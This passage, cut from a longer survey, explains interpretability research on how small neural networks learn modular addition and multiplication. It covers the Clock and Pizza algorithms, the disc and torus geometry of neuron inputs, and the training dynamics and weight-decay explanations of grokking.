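to the logit for c. That is about 0.135 for the correct answer, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. The noise in a single neuron is therefore more than three times its signal, but the signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons while the noise grows only with its square root.

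Trained ReLU networks may not have exact cosines either. In Swaroop's networks, the input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. In untrained ReLU networks with 64 neurons, square waves did slightly better than cosines (44% against 37%). A perfect square wave contains an extra wave at three times the main frequency and a third of the main wave's size. In Swaroop's widest trained networks, the extra wave was 0.22 times the size of the main one, so the weights were somewhere between a cosine and a square wave. A study by He and colleagues found smaller traces of the same extra waves.

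### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues arrived at a similar explanation from one-layer transformers whose attention is fixed and equal, which leaves the ReLU layer to do all the multiplication. They studied one network trained on addition modulo 59 in detail. Its neurons also had output phases almost exactly twice their input phases, and the phases were roughly evenly spread. As the number of neurons grows, a sum over evenly spread phases approaches an integral, and this one has an exact value:

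$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. Together, the 512 neurons, divided among four key frequencies, approximate the area. This is the same cancellation that He and colleagues describe, but for ReLU and with a way to measure how imperfect the cancellation is. The actual error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size.

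Yip and colleagues also bounded the error without running the layer on every input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. The resulting bounds, between 48% and 70%, are well below the 100% error from treating the layer's output as zero, but 11 to 16 times the actual error. The method can't account for errors in neighbouring regions that cancel out, so most of the layer's accuracy still has no short explanation.

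The pattern was common but not universal among 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed phase doubling at all key frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases. The integral was nevertheless accurate to within 10% for 82% of the key frequencies in the 100 networks.

### Multiplication by discrete logarithm

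Gromov's networks also learned to multiply, but Gromov had no formula for their weights. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, supplied one for prime p. Their formula adds exponents instead of multiplying numbers, as in the previous section. The exponent that turns a fixed base g into a modulo p is the discrete logarithm of a, and these logarithms wrap around after p − 1. The input weight for a is therefore

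$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{p-1}\log_g a+\varphi\Big)$$

The weights for b and c change in the same way, and the phase rule is the same as for addition. The network does not calculate logarithms, because its input weights are a lookup table. No power of g equals 0, so an extra neuron handles that case. It is active only when an input is 0, and it raises only the logit for 0.

Doshi and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on multiplication modulo 97. When they listed its weights in order of logarithm, the neurons were close to periodic, as the formula predicts. Nguyen later found the same structure in the transformer described in the previous section, and in follow-up runs with ten primes from 59 to 113. Nguyen mistakenly writes that Doshi and colleagues analysed their weights with the numbers in the usual order. The actual difference is that the formula uses all the frequencies,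 while Nguyen's transformers used four to seven. For addition, Gromov's formula and the transformer differ in the same way.

### Polynomials that resist

Gromov's formula extends to any function of the form $f_1(a)+f_2(b)$. For a² + b², for example, a² and b² replace a and b in the cosines. It also extends to $h(f_1(a)+f_2(b))$ if h is invertible, because h then only relabels the answers. For (a + b)², the formula is right only about half the time, since most squares have two square roots and the output weights use only one. Adding the output weights for both roots would fix this.

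Doshi and colleagues suggest that training succeeds on exactly the functions of this form, whether or not h is invertible. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms as $f_1$ and $f_2$. The researchers trained networks of 5,000 neurons on half of all pairs modulo 97, then changed each polynomial slightly so that it no longer had the form.

| Polynomial | Accuracy on unseen pairs | With an added term | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
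|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | + ab | 2.3% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | − a² | 3.9% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | − b | 72.3% |

The results fit the hypothesis, but nobody has proved it, and the 72.3% suggests that failure can be partial. Gromov found another partial failure with a² + ab + b². Accuracy was about 97% when the network trained on 73% of the pairs, and reached 100% only when it trained on more than 95% of them. Accuracy on a³ + ab² + b never rose above 1%.

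Doshi and colleagues used their formulas to build a deeper network for these polynomials, with one block to multiply out each term and another to add the terms. A softmax between the blocks turns each block's output into a nearly certain choice of one number. The network computed 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97 correctly for all 9,409 pairs of a and b. A network can therefore represent such a polynomial exactly, even though training on examples has so far failed to find the weights.

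## Whether different networks learn different modular addition algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that transformers learn different algorithms for modular addition depending on whether their attention varies with the input or is constant. This result became a well-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis fails on modular addition, explaining one network may not help much in understanding another. Two replies from 2025 dispute the counterexample.

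### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared two of them closely, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. They concluded that the first used the clock algorithm, and they named the second model's algorithm Pizza. At a frequency k, with $w = 2\pi k/59$, the two algorithms work as follows.

| | Clock | Pizza |
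|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Points on a circle at the angles wa and wb | The same |
| Combining them | Multiply coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b) | Average the two points, then double the angle of the midpoint |
| Non-linear operation | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Logit for c | $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ | $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$ |

Constant attention can only add the two points, so it passes on their midpoint:

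$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint is inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°, so their midpoint is at 90°. Doubling that angle gives 180°, the position of 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10 is on the other side of the centre, at 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, which is also the position of 6, the remainder when 18 is divided by 12.

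A ReLU layer can double an angle because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is never more than 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$, and because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

$$|x| - |y| \approx \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos(w(a+b))$$

and the same calculation with axes turned by 45° gives the sine. Trained networks use many more than two directions, as in the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues described.

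### Opposite points and extra circles

The extra factor in the Pizza logit is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, 8 and 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint, so no later layer could distinguish them. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but modulo 59 the factor still falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite.

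Using more circles makes up for this weakness because different pairs of numbers are opposite at different frequencies. The constant-attention network has its main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, but their factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. Those last two circles are weakest for numbers that differ by 10 and 2, respectively.

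Zhong and colleagues tested this by circle isolation, which keeps only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, but elsewhere they give 99.7% for the three main circles, so the exact figure is uncertain. The ordinary-attention network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

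When only one circle was left in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in all 59³ logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas overlap, so the 75% does not mean the network was partly a Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, made artificial Pizza logits and found that Clock waves explained 81% of their variance.

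The constant-attention network also had a second set of circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Such a circle adds

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logit for c, where w still belongs to the main circle. For opposite points, $w(a-b)$ is 180° and the first factor becomes +1, so the extra circle is most useful exactly where the main one fails. In this network the extra circles made little difference to the answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training and that weight decay later shrank them.

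Yip and colleagues found the same term in their constant-attention networks, where it mattered much more. In about 84% of neurons, the second-largest wave had twice the frequency of the largest. In the network they studied most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits and the Pizza formula 86%. When they kept only the contribution of the ReLU's absolute-value part, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The network therefore doubles angles in the Pizza manner and then corrects the result so that it resembles a Clock's, which makes the shape of the final logits poor evidence of how a network computed them.

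### Two metrics and a gradual change of architecture

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding has the same effect on a logit as the same change to the second's. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over a sample S of inputs and answers:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

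The logit for c is $Q_{abc}$, and the embeddings of a and b are $E_a$ and $E_b$. A Pizza network's logits depend only on the sum $E_a + E_b$, so the gradients of $Q_{abc}$ with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$ are identical. A Clock network multiplies the embeddings, so the gradient for each input depends on the other input and the two usually differ.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b:

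$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation among all pairs}}$$

If the difference between the inputs determines the logit completely, q is 0. If the difference has no influence, q is close to 1.

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

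Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two designs by mixing the learned attention pattern with a constant one in the proportions α and 1 − α. They called α the attention rate. At a width of 128, networks with a low attention rate scored as Pizzas and those with a high rate as Clocks, with a clear transition between them. When they varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

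These results apply to networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed the test for circularity. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those networks' algorithms.

### Cosets and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

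McCracken and colleagues replied in May 2025 that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits arithmetic with a large modulus into separate problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, so the answer modulo 91 is 10.

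Each of these lists is a coset, meaning a subgroup shifted by a fixed amount. In modular addition, a subgroup is a set of numbers in which adding or subtracting any two members gives another member. Modulo 6, the set {0, 3} is a subgroup, and shifting it by 1 and by 2 gives the cosets {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A wave can have the same value at every member of a coset. Modulo 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it has the same value at all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, and these numbers form a coset.

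A prime modulus such as 113 has no subgroups except {0} and the whole set, so the theorem can't split it. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, whose members are close together on a frequency's circle without coinciding. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, so 0, 8, 16 and their negatives form a neighbourhood, while 4 is almost opposite 0. In general, an approximate coset around c is

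$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

where d is the step that moves one place around the circle. In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency narrows the answer down to such a neighbourhood, and adding the logits from all frequencies picks out the number that is in every one.

The bound given earlier for random frequencies explains why roughly log n of them are enough. It can be rearranged to limit the probability that any wrong answer comes within δm of the correct one:

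$$\text{probability of failure} \le \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{e\,\delta}{\pi}\right)^{m/2}$$

The number of wrong answers grows in proportion to n, but with δ = 0.1 each extra frequency multiplies the bound by 0.29. A modulus 100 times larger therefore needs only about four more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many moduli and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention. With a modulus of 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

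Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, as in Gromov's formula. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, which accounts for the difference between Gromov's networks and the transformers. McCracken and colleagues do not know why either addition has this effect.

Their account correctly predicts how many frequencies to expect, but it is less informative about individual neurons. They prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they note in their appendix that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies this. The evidence that the neurons are sinusoidal is therefore more informative than the proof. In plain networks, they replaced every neuron with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy across many training settings. The theorem doesn't settle the original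 dispute, because it is compatible with both multiplying in the attention layer and taking absolute values in the MLP.

### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They grouped the MLP neurons in Zhong and colleagues' two published networks by frequency and examined each group's values just before the ReLU, where a Clock and a Pizza should differ most. A Clock's attention has already formed the point at the angle w(a + b), so the neurons' inputs should trace a circle. A Pizza's neurons receive the midpoint between the points for a and b, and the midpoints of all pairs fill a disc.

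Both networks had the disc. In each, two principal components (the directions in which the values vary most) accounted for more than 99% of the variance. That figure alone would not rule out a Clock, because a circle is also two-dimensional. The disc shape is the evidence against a Clock, and the ordinary-attention network had points all the way in to the centre.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trace the disc to the neurons' phases. Suppose that a neuron receives $\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\chi)$. If φ = χ, this equals

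$$\cos\varphi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb)$$

so every neuron in the group is a mixture of the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. If φ and χ are independent, the group needs all four of $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. These place a on one circle and b on another, and together the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together had this shape, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four components. The disc is a flattened torus, since adding the two circles' coordinates turns the second into the first.

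A torus has no weak point for opposite numbers. The neuron's input can also be written as

$$2\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)+\varphi-\chi}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)+\varphi+\chi}{2}\Big)$$

When the phases are equal, the first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so opposite inputs make all of them inactive. When the phases are independent, the factor is zero for different neurons at different values of a − b, so some neurons are always active. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports independent, evenly distributed phases, the condition for a torus, in networks with separate weights for each input.

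This explains why the 2023 metrics can mislead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with side-by-side inputs had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock does, even though they have no attention to multiply with. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in ReLU networks of this kind, trained with various learning rules. They correctly concluded that these networks were not Pizzas, but ruling out a Pizza does not show that a network is a Clock that multiplies using attention.

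### How much of the Clock remains

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which already excludes a Clock. The conclusion therefore depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a ReLU neuron trained by itself without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. This result does not cover whole networks trained with weight decay, but it means that researchers have to check for single-frequency neurons instead of assuming them.

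The checks favour the disc, but only as an approximation. Across hundreds of newly trained transformers, neurons in those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had very similar phases, mostly close to equal. But some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also carry a wave in a + b before the ReLU, according to an appendix. Attention must have produced this wave by multiplying, which is why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call attention a weak non-linearity. The two kinds of transformer also differ in average gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlap.

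In Nanda and colleagues' network, attention formed the products at only two of the five key frequencies, so a Clock in which attention does all the multiplying doesn't fully describe that network either. Newer evidence suggests that the ReLU usually does more of the multiplying than attention, at least for addition modulo 59.

The account of the output has held up much better. In all these networks, each frequency favours answers whose angle is close to that of a + b. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that many studies of modular addition have found circles in both the embeddings and the last layer's weights. In disc networks, the logits at one frequency form a ring with some thickness, because their size still depends on a − b. The ring is closer to a perfect circle in torus networks.

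Whether two of these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. McCracken and colleagues compare Clocks and Pizzas to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. They also place their theorem at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes what problem a system solves. Marr's algorithmic level describes how the system solves it. By that classification, the networks could share the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and still use different algorithms. Papers from 2026 have not settled on one usage. Nguyen, for example, presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms and also cites the theorem as a framework that unifies them.

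Comparing what each description predicts is more useful. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how many frequencies a network needs, and the difference between disc and torus hardly matters for that prediction. The disc description, unlike the theorem, also predicts which sums will fail when a researcher deletes all the circles but one, and this prediction was correct for the constant-attention network.

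It seems to be wrong about the ordinary-attention network, whose accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b even though its neurons also receive a disc. Circle isolation had removed the circle of twice the frequency from the embedding, so that circle can't be the reason. The most likely remaining explanations are neurons with unequal phases and the products formed by attention, so the small part of the variance outside the disc may matter out of proportion to its size.

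## How the modular addition circuit forms during training

Once researchers know which waves a finished network uses, they can look for them in copies saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues did this with their transformer for addition modulo 113. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes over the training data), so this measure did not show any progress during that time.

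"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" defines two measures based on its ablations of the trained network. Both start by writing the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low when the Fourier circuit can add on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can answer those pairs without the circuit. Memorized answers should not depend much on a few particular waves, so removing five frequencies should hardly affect them.

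### Three phases of one training run

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Loss on unseen pairs | High | High | Drops suddenly |

As the circuit forms, the ordinary loss barely changes on either training or unseen pairs, but the excluded loss rises. The network still answers the training pairs correctly, but it increasingly relies on the key frequencies to do so. This is good evidence that the circuit gradually replaces memorization, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improves.

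The jump in test accuracy comes late because the logits add up the contributions of the circuit and of memorization. Suppose that on some unseen pair the circuit puts the correct answer 6 logits ahead of a wrong one, but leftover memorization favours the wrong one by 8, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the leftover shrinks to 5, the network gets it right, although nothing inside it changed abruptly. The name "cleanup" is slightly misleading because restricted loss keeps falling in this phase, so the circuit is still improving while memorization fades. The two measures don't show how much of the jump is due to each change.

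Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient is tiny, so weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without the delay.

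In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay in two-layer networks trained on the same task, with random labels on 10% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the networks fitted every training label, including the random ones, but got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, they were almost perfect on the correctly labeled training pairs, the randomly labeled ones and the unseen pairs. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ they still generalized but no longer reproduced the random labels, and at 10⁻³ training failed to converge.

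### Why large margins favour single waves

The phases do not explain why the circuit consists of waves. That question is separate from the delay, because waves also appear without any unseen pairs. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* shows them emerging in a plain network trained on the full distribution of sums modulo 71.

The theorem described earlier from *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani et al., 2023) suggests an answer. In a network of squaring neurons, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight. A network that already gets every answer right can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. The best balance between the two is reached by weights that give the largest possible margin for their size.

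To see why this favours waves, take one neuron with input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights w(c) that average zero. It adds $(u(a)+v(b))^2\,w(c)$ to the logit for c. If we average the correct answer's lead over all pairs, the terms in $u(a)^2$ and $v(b)^2$ cancel, since they favour no particular answer. Writing u, v and w as sums of waves with amplitudes $A_k$, $B_k$, $C_k$ and phases $\varphi_k$, $\chi_k$, $\psi_k$ gives

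$$\text{average lead} = \tfrac12\sum_k A_kB_kC_k\cos(\varphi_k+\chi_k-\psi_k)$$

The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the input phases, which is the phase rule in Gromov's formula. Because the three amplitudes are multiplied together, the total over frequencies is largest when a neuron uses only one frequency. If the neuron splits each list of weights equally between two frequencies, every amplitude falls by a factor of √2. Each product then falls from 1 to 0.354, and the two products add up to 0.707.

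If only the average over wrong answers mattered, every neuron could use the same frequency. But the margin depends on the closest wrong answer, which scores only slightly below the correct one when there is a single frequency, so the theorem requires all the frequencies.

The theorem assumes that the network trains on the complete addition table and has a wide layer of neurons that square their inputs. It measures the network's size by adding the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds the squares. The theorem identifies the best solution but does not show that training reaches it. Sager and colleagues found that the effective size of the finished circuit varied across learning rules but hardly at all across random seeds.

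### Competition inside a neuron

He and colleagues studied how training gets from random weights to single waves. They showed that while the weights are very small, reducing the loss is approximately the same as increasing the average lead, so the calculation above also describes the start of training. In their network both inputs share one list of weights. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in a neuron's input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the phase misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then, approximately,

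$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

The frequencies do not affect one another at this stage. Each one's growth rate depends on its own size and alignment, and training also shifts its phases towards D = 0. A frequency that starts with D above 90° shrinks at first.

Small initial differences between frequencies become large because growth speeds up with size. If two aligned frequencies each have α = √2 β and one starts 10% larger, then by the time the smaller has grown tenfold, the larger has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as large as the smaller. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which the likely winner is the frequency that starts with a large magnitude and a small misalignment.

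The proof covers only part of this claim. It shows that the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate if all frequencies start with the same magnitude. It also assumes squaring neurons, very small starting weights and training on the complete addition table. In practice, squaring often made training unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest, while ReLU reliably produced the waves.

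A ReLU neuron does not always end up with a single wave, however. Memana considered one neuron trained alone on the complete table, without weight decay, for a prime modulus p of at least 5. The neuron starts out active only for 0 + 0, and its output weight for the correct answer is lower than for the others. Training weakens its response to that pair until the neuron is inactive on every input, at which point the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. Apart from a constant, the weights form a spike at 0, which contains every frequency equally, each with a share of 2/(p − 1), or 1.8% for p = 113. In a second construction, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol helped to develop, the neuron stays active, memorizes one sum, and has the same flat spectrum.

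These outcomes have a positive probability under random starting weights, so a single neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. But they must be very rare for a large modulus, since both constructions need exactly one active pair and random weights make about half of all pairs active. They don't contradict the theorems about squaring neurons, which have no inactive range. With weight decay, the weights of a permanently inactive neuron would shrink towards zero.

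Earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks, so He and colleagues chose the Fourier basis in advance. Wang and colleagues derived it from the training data. For each first input x, they tabulate how often each second input y occurs with each answer z, and call this table a probability signature. For addition, the table pairs y with y + x, so it represents a shift by x. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are eigenvectors shared by all these shifts. While the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data through these tables, so each frequency evolves separately. Weight decay then eliminates the frequencies that grow too slowly.

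For XOR applied to the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63, the same method correctly predicted patterns from a set called the Hadamard basis rather than Fourier waves. In a small direct test on addition modulo 7, about half of the 50 trained neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the frequency that the simplified equations predicted. Chance would give about a third, because there are only three frequencies.

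Wang and colleagues assume small weights and treat their equations as valid only for part of training. The equations also require an activation function whose Taylor expansion around zero has a squared term. Tanh has no such term, and their tanh networks generalized poorly. But Swaroop's tanh networks learned addition, so there must be a way to learn it that this analysis doesn't cover.

### A revised timeline

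He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but their stages differ from those of Nanda and colleagues. They trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. In the memorization stage, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and about 70% on the others. It had not yet generalized, because it can't distinguish a + b from b + a and so got an unseen pair right if the reversed pair was in the training set, but failed on all the rest. During this stage, the network first learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, and its accuracy on the remaining training pairs temporarily fell to zero.

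In the next stage, the loss still pushed the weights to grow while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated, the weights shrank, and accuracy slowly approached 100%.

In both accounts, weight decay removes whatever does not fit the final waves, but the earlier stages differ. In the 2023 run, the network did not use the key frequencies during memorization, and its weights were shrinking when the loss on unseen pairs dropped. In the 2026 run, the network already formed a noisy version of the waves during memorization, and its weights were still growing during the drop. The networks differ in architecture, modulus and the share of data used for training, so neither timeline is likely to apply to every network.

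### Rival explanations of the delay

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between memorization and a generalizing circuit. Memorization is quicker to learn, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger logits with weights of the same total size, so weight decay eventually favours it. The paper also hypothesizes that memorization becomes less efficient as the number of training pairs grows, which implies a critical dataset size below which weight decay should favour memorization instead.

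Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already generalized perfectly and continuing to train them on fewer pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell, an effect they call ungrokking. This is strong evidence for the efficiency account, because if the circuit were only slow to find, further training on fewer pairs should not remove it. The evidence for a critical dataset size is weaker. Networks that started from the generalizing solution ended up at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but one trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified, since the starting weights also affect which circuits a network learns.

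Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, proved that for addition modulo q, every network that fits the training entries with the smallest possible weights generalizes almost perfectly in the limit of large q. A network can produce the whole addition table with small weights by using roughly log q frequencies. As q grows, it becomes vanishingly unlikely that another table with equally small weights fits the training entries but is wrong elsewhere on a fixed share of entries. An addition table is a Latin square, meaning that every symbol appears once in each row and column. No learning method can generalize this well on a random Latin square, because too many squares fit the same training entries.

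The theorem assumes a wide ReLU network and a fixed share of visible entries. Experiments modulo 97 agree with the theorem, though it doesn't show that training reaches a smallest-weight solution. Gu and colleagues shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table until the polynomial for it had 9,118 terms. All 30 networks trained on the shuffled table memorized it and then generalized, while 24 networks trained on tables with no such hidden structure stayed below 0.14% accuracy on unseen entries.

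*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, with larger weights at the end of training than at the start. Weight decay is therefore not always necessary, but this does not refute the efficiency account, which concerns the size of the generalizing solution's weights relative to the memorizing solution's, not the starting weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compares the weights at memorization and at generalization. In all 14 runs with a real delay between the two, the weights were smaller at generalization, with a median ratio of 0.42.

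Smaller weights could still be a result of generalization rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds some truth in two views. One is that weights must reach a suitable size before a network can generalize. The other, from Varma and colleagues, is that the efficient circuit comes first and allows the weights to shrink. Mallinar and Beaglehole show in *Emergence in non-neural models* that gradient descent is not essential to grokking either. They use recursive feature machines, which learn modular arithmetic by repeatedly re-weighting their input features. Weight decay is probably the usual reason small transformers eventually generalize after memorizing, but it can't explain every case of grokking.

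### Predicting when the jump will come

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Restricted and excluded loss also require the key frequencies, which researchers know only after training. He and colleagues avoid this last problem by measuring how concentrated each neuron's weights are in the Fourier basis, whichever frequencies they use. For Fourier coefficients $\nu_i$, their measure is

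$$\frac{\sum_i \nu_i^4}{\big(\sum_i \nu_i^2\big)^2}$$

which is 1 if a single coefficient is non-zero and 1/n if n coefficients are equally large. It still requires researchers to know that waves are the right patterns to look for.

Several papers from 2026 try to predict the delay from training settings instead. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, so halving either should double the delay. Its exponential formula for the approach to generalization explained a median of 97% of the variance across 39 runs, but those runs were selected because the formula explained more than 90%. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) presents its delay law as a complement to circuit efficiency, which predicts the solution the network settles on but not how long the transition takes.

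The shrinking of the weights during training may signal that generalization is approaching. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that networks whose weights shrank faster grokked sooner, although the size of the weights at memorization did not predict the delay. The paper conjectures that networks generalize when their weights fall to between 0.3 and 0.5 of their size at memorization. Its data fit this only loosely, since about a quarter of the runs generalized at a ratio of 0.54 or more.

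The delay before generalization may not occur. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus grows. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size produced a delay in all ten random seeds. Even where grokking is reliable, its timing varies. In Gu and colleagues' runs on shuffled addition tables, the optimization seed accounted for about 93% of the variance in when grokking occurred.

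## Composing elements of non-commutative groups

In modular addition, a + b always equals b + a, but the result of two card shuffles can depend on which is done first. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the last two and then the first two gives ACB and then CAB. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA.

The six shuffles of three cards form a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into one, where (ab)c = a(bc), one element (here, leaving the cards alone) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For shuffles, ab means doing b first and then a. The numbers modulo 113 are also a group, with addition as the rule. Mathematicians call the group of all shuffles of n items $S_n$. $S_5$ has 120 elements and $S_6$ has 720.

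*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that a network could use to combine the elements of any finite group. The clock algorithm is a special case of it.

### Shuffles as matrices

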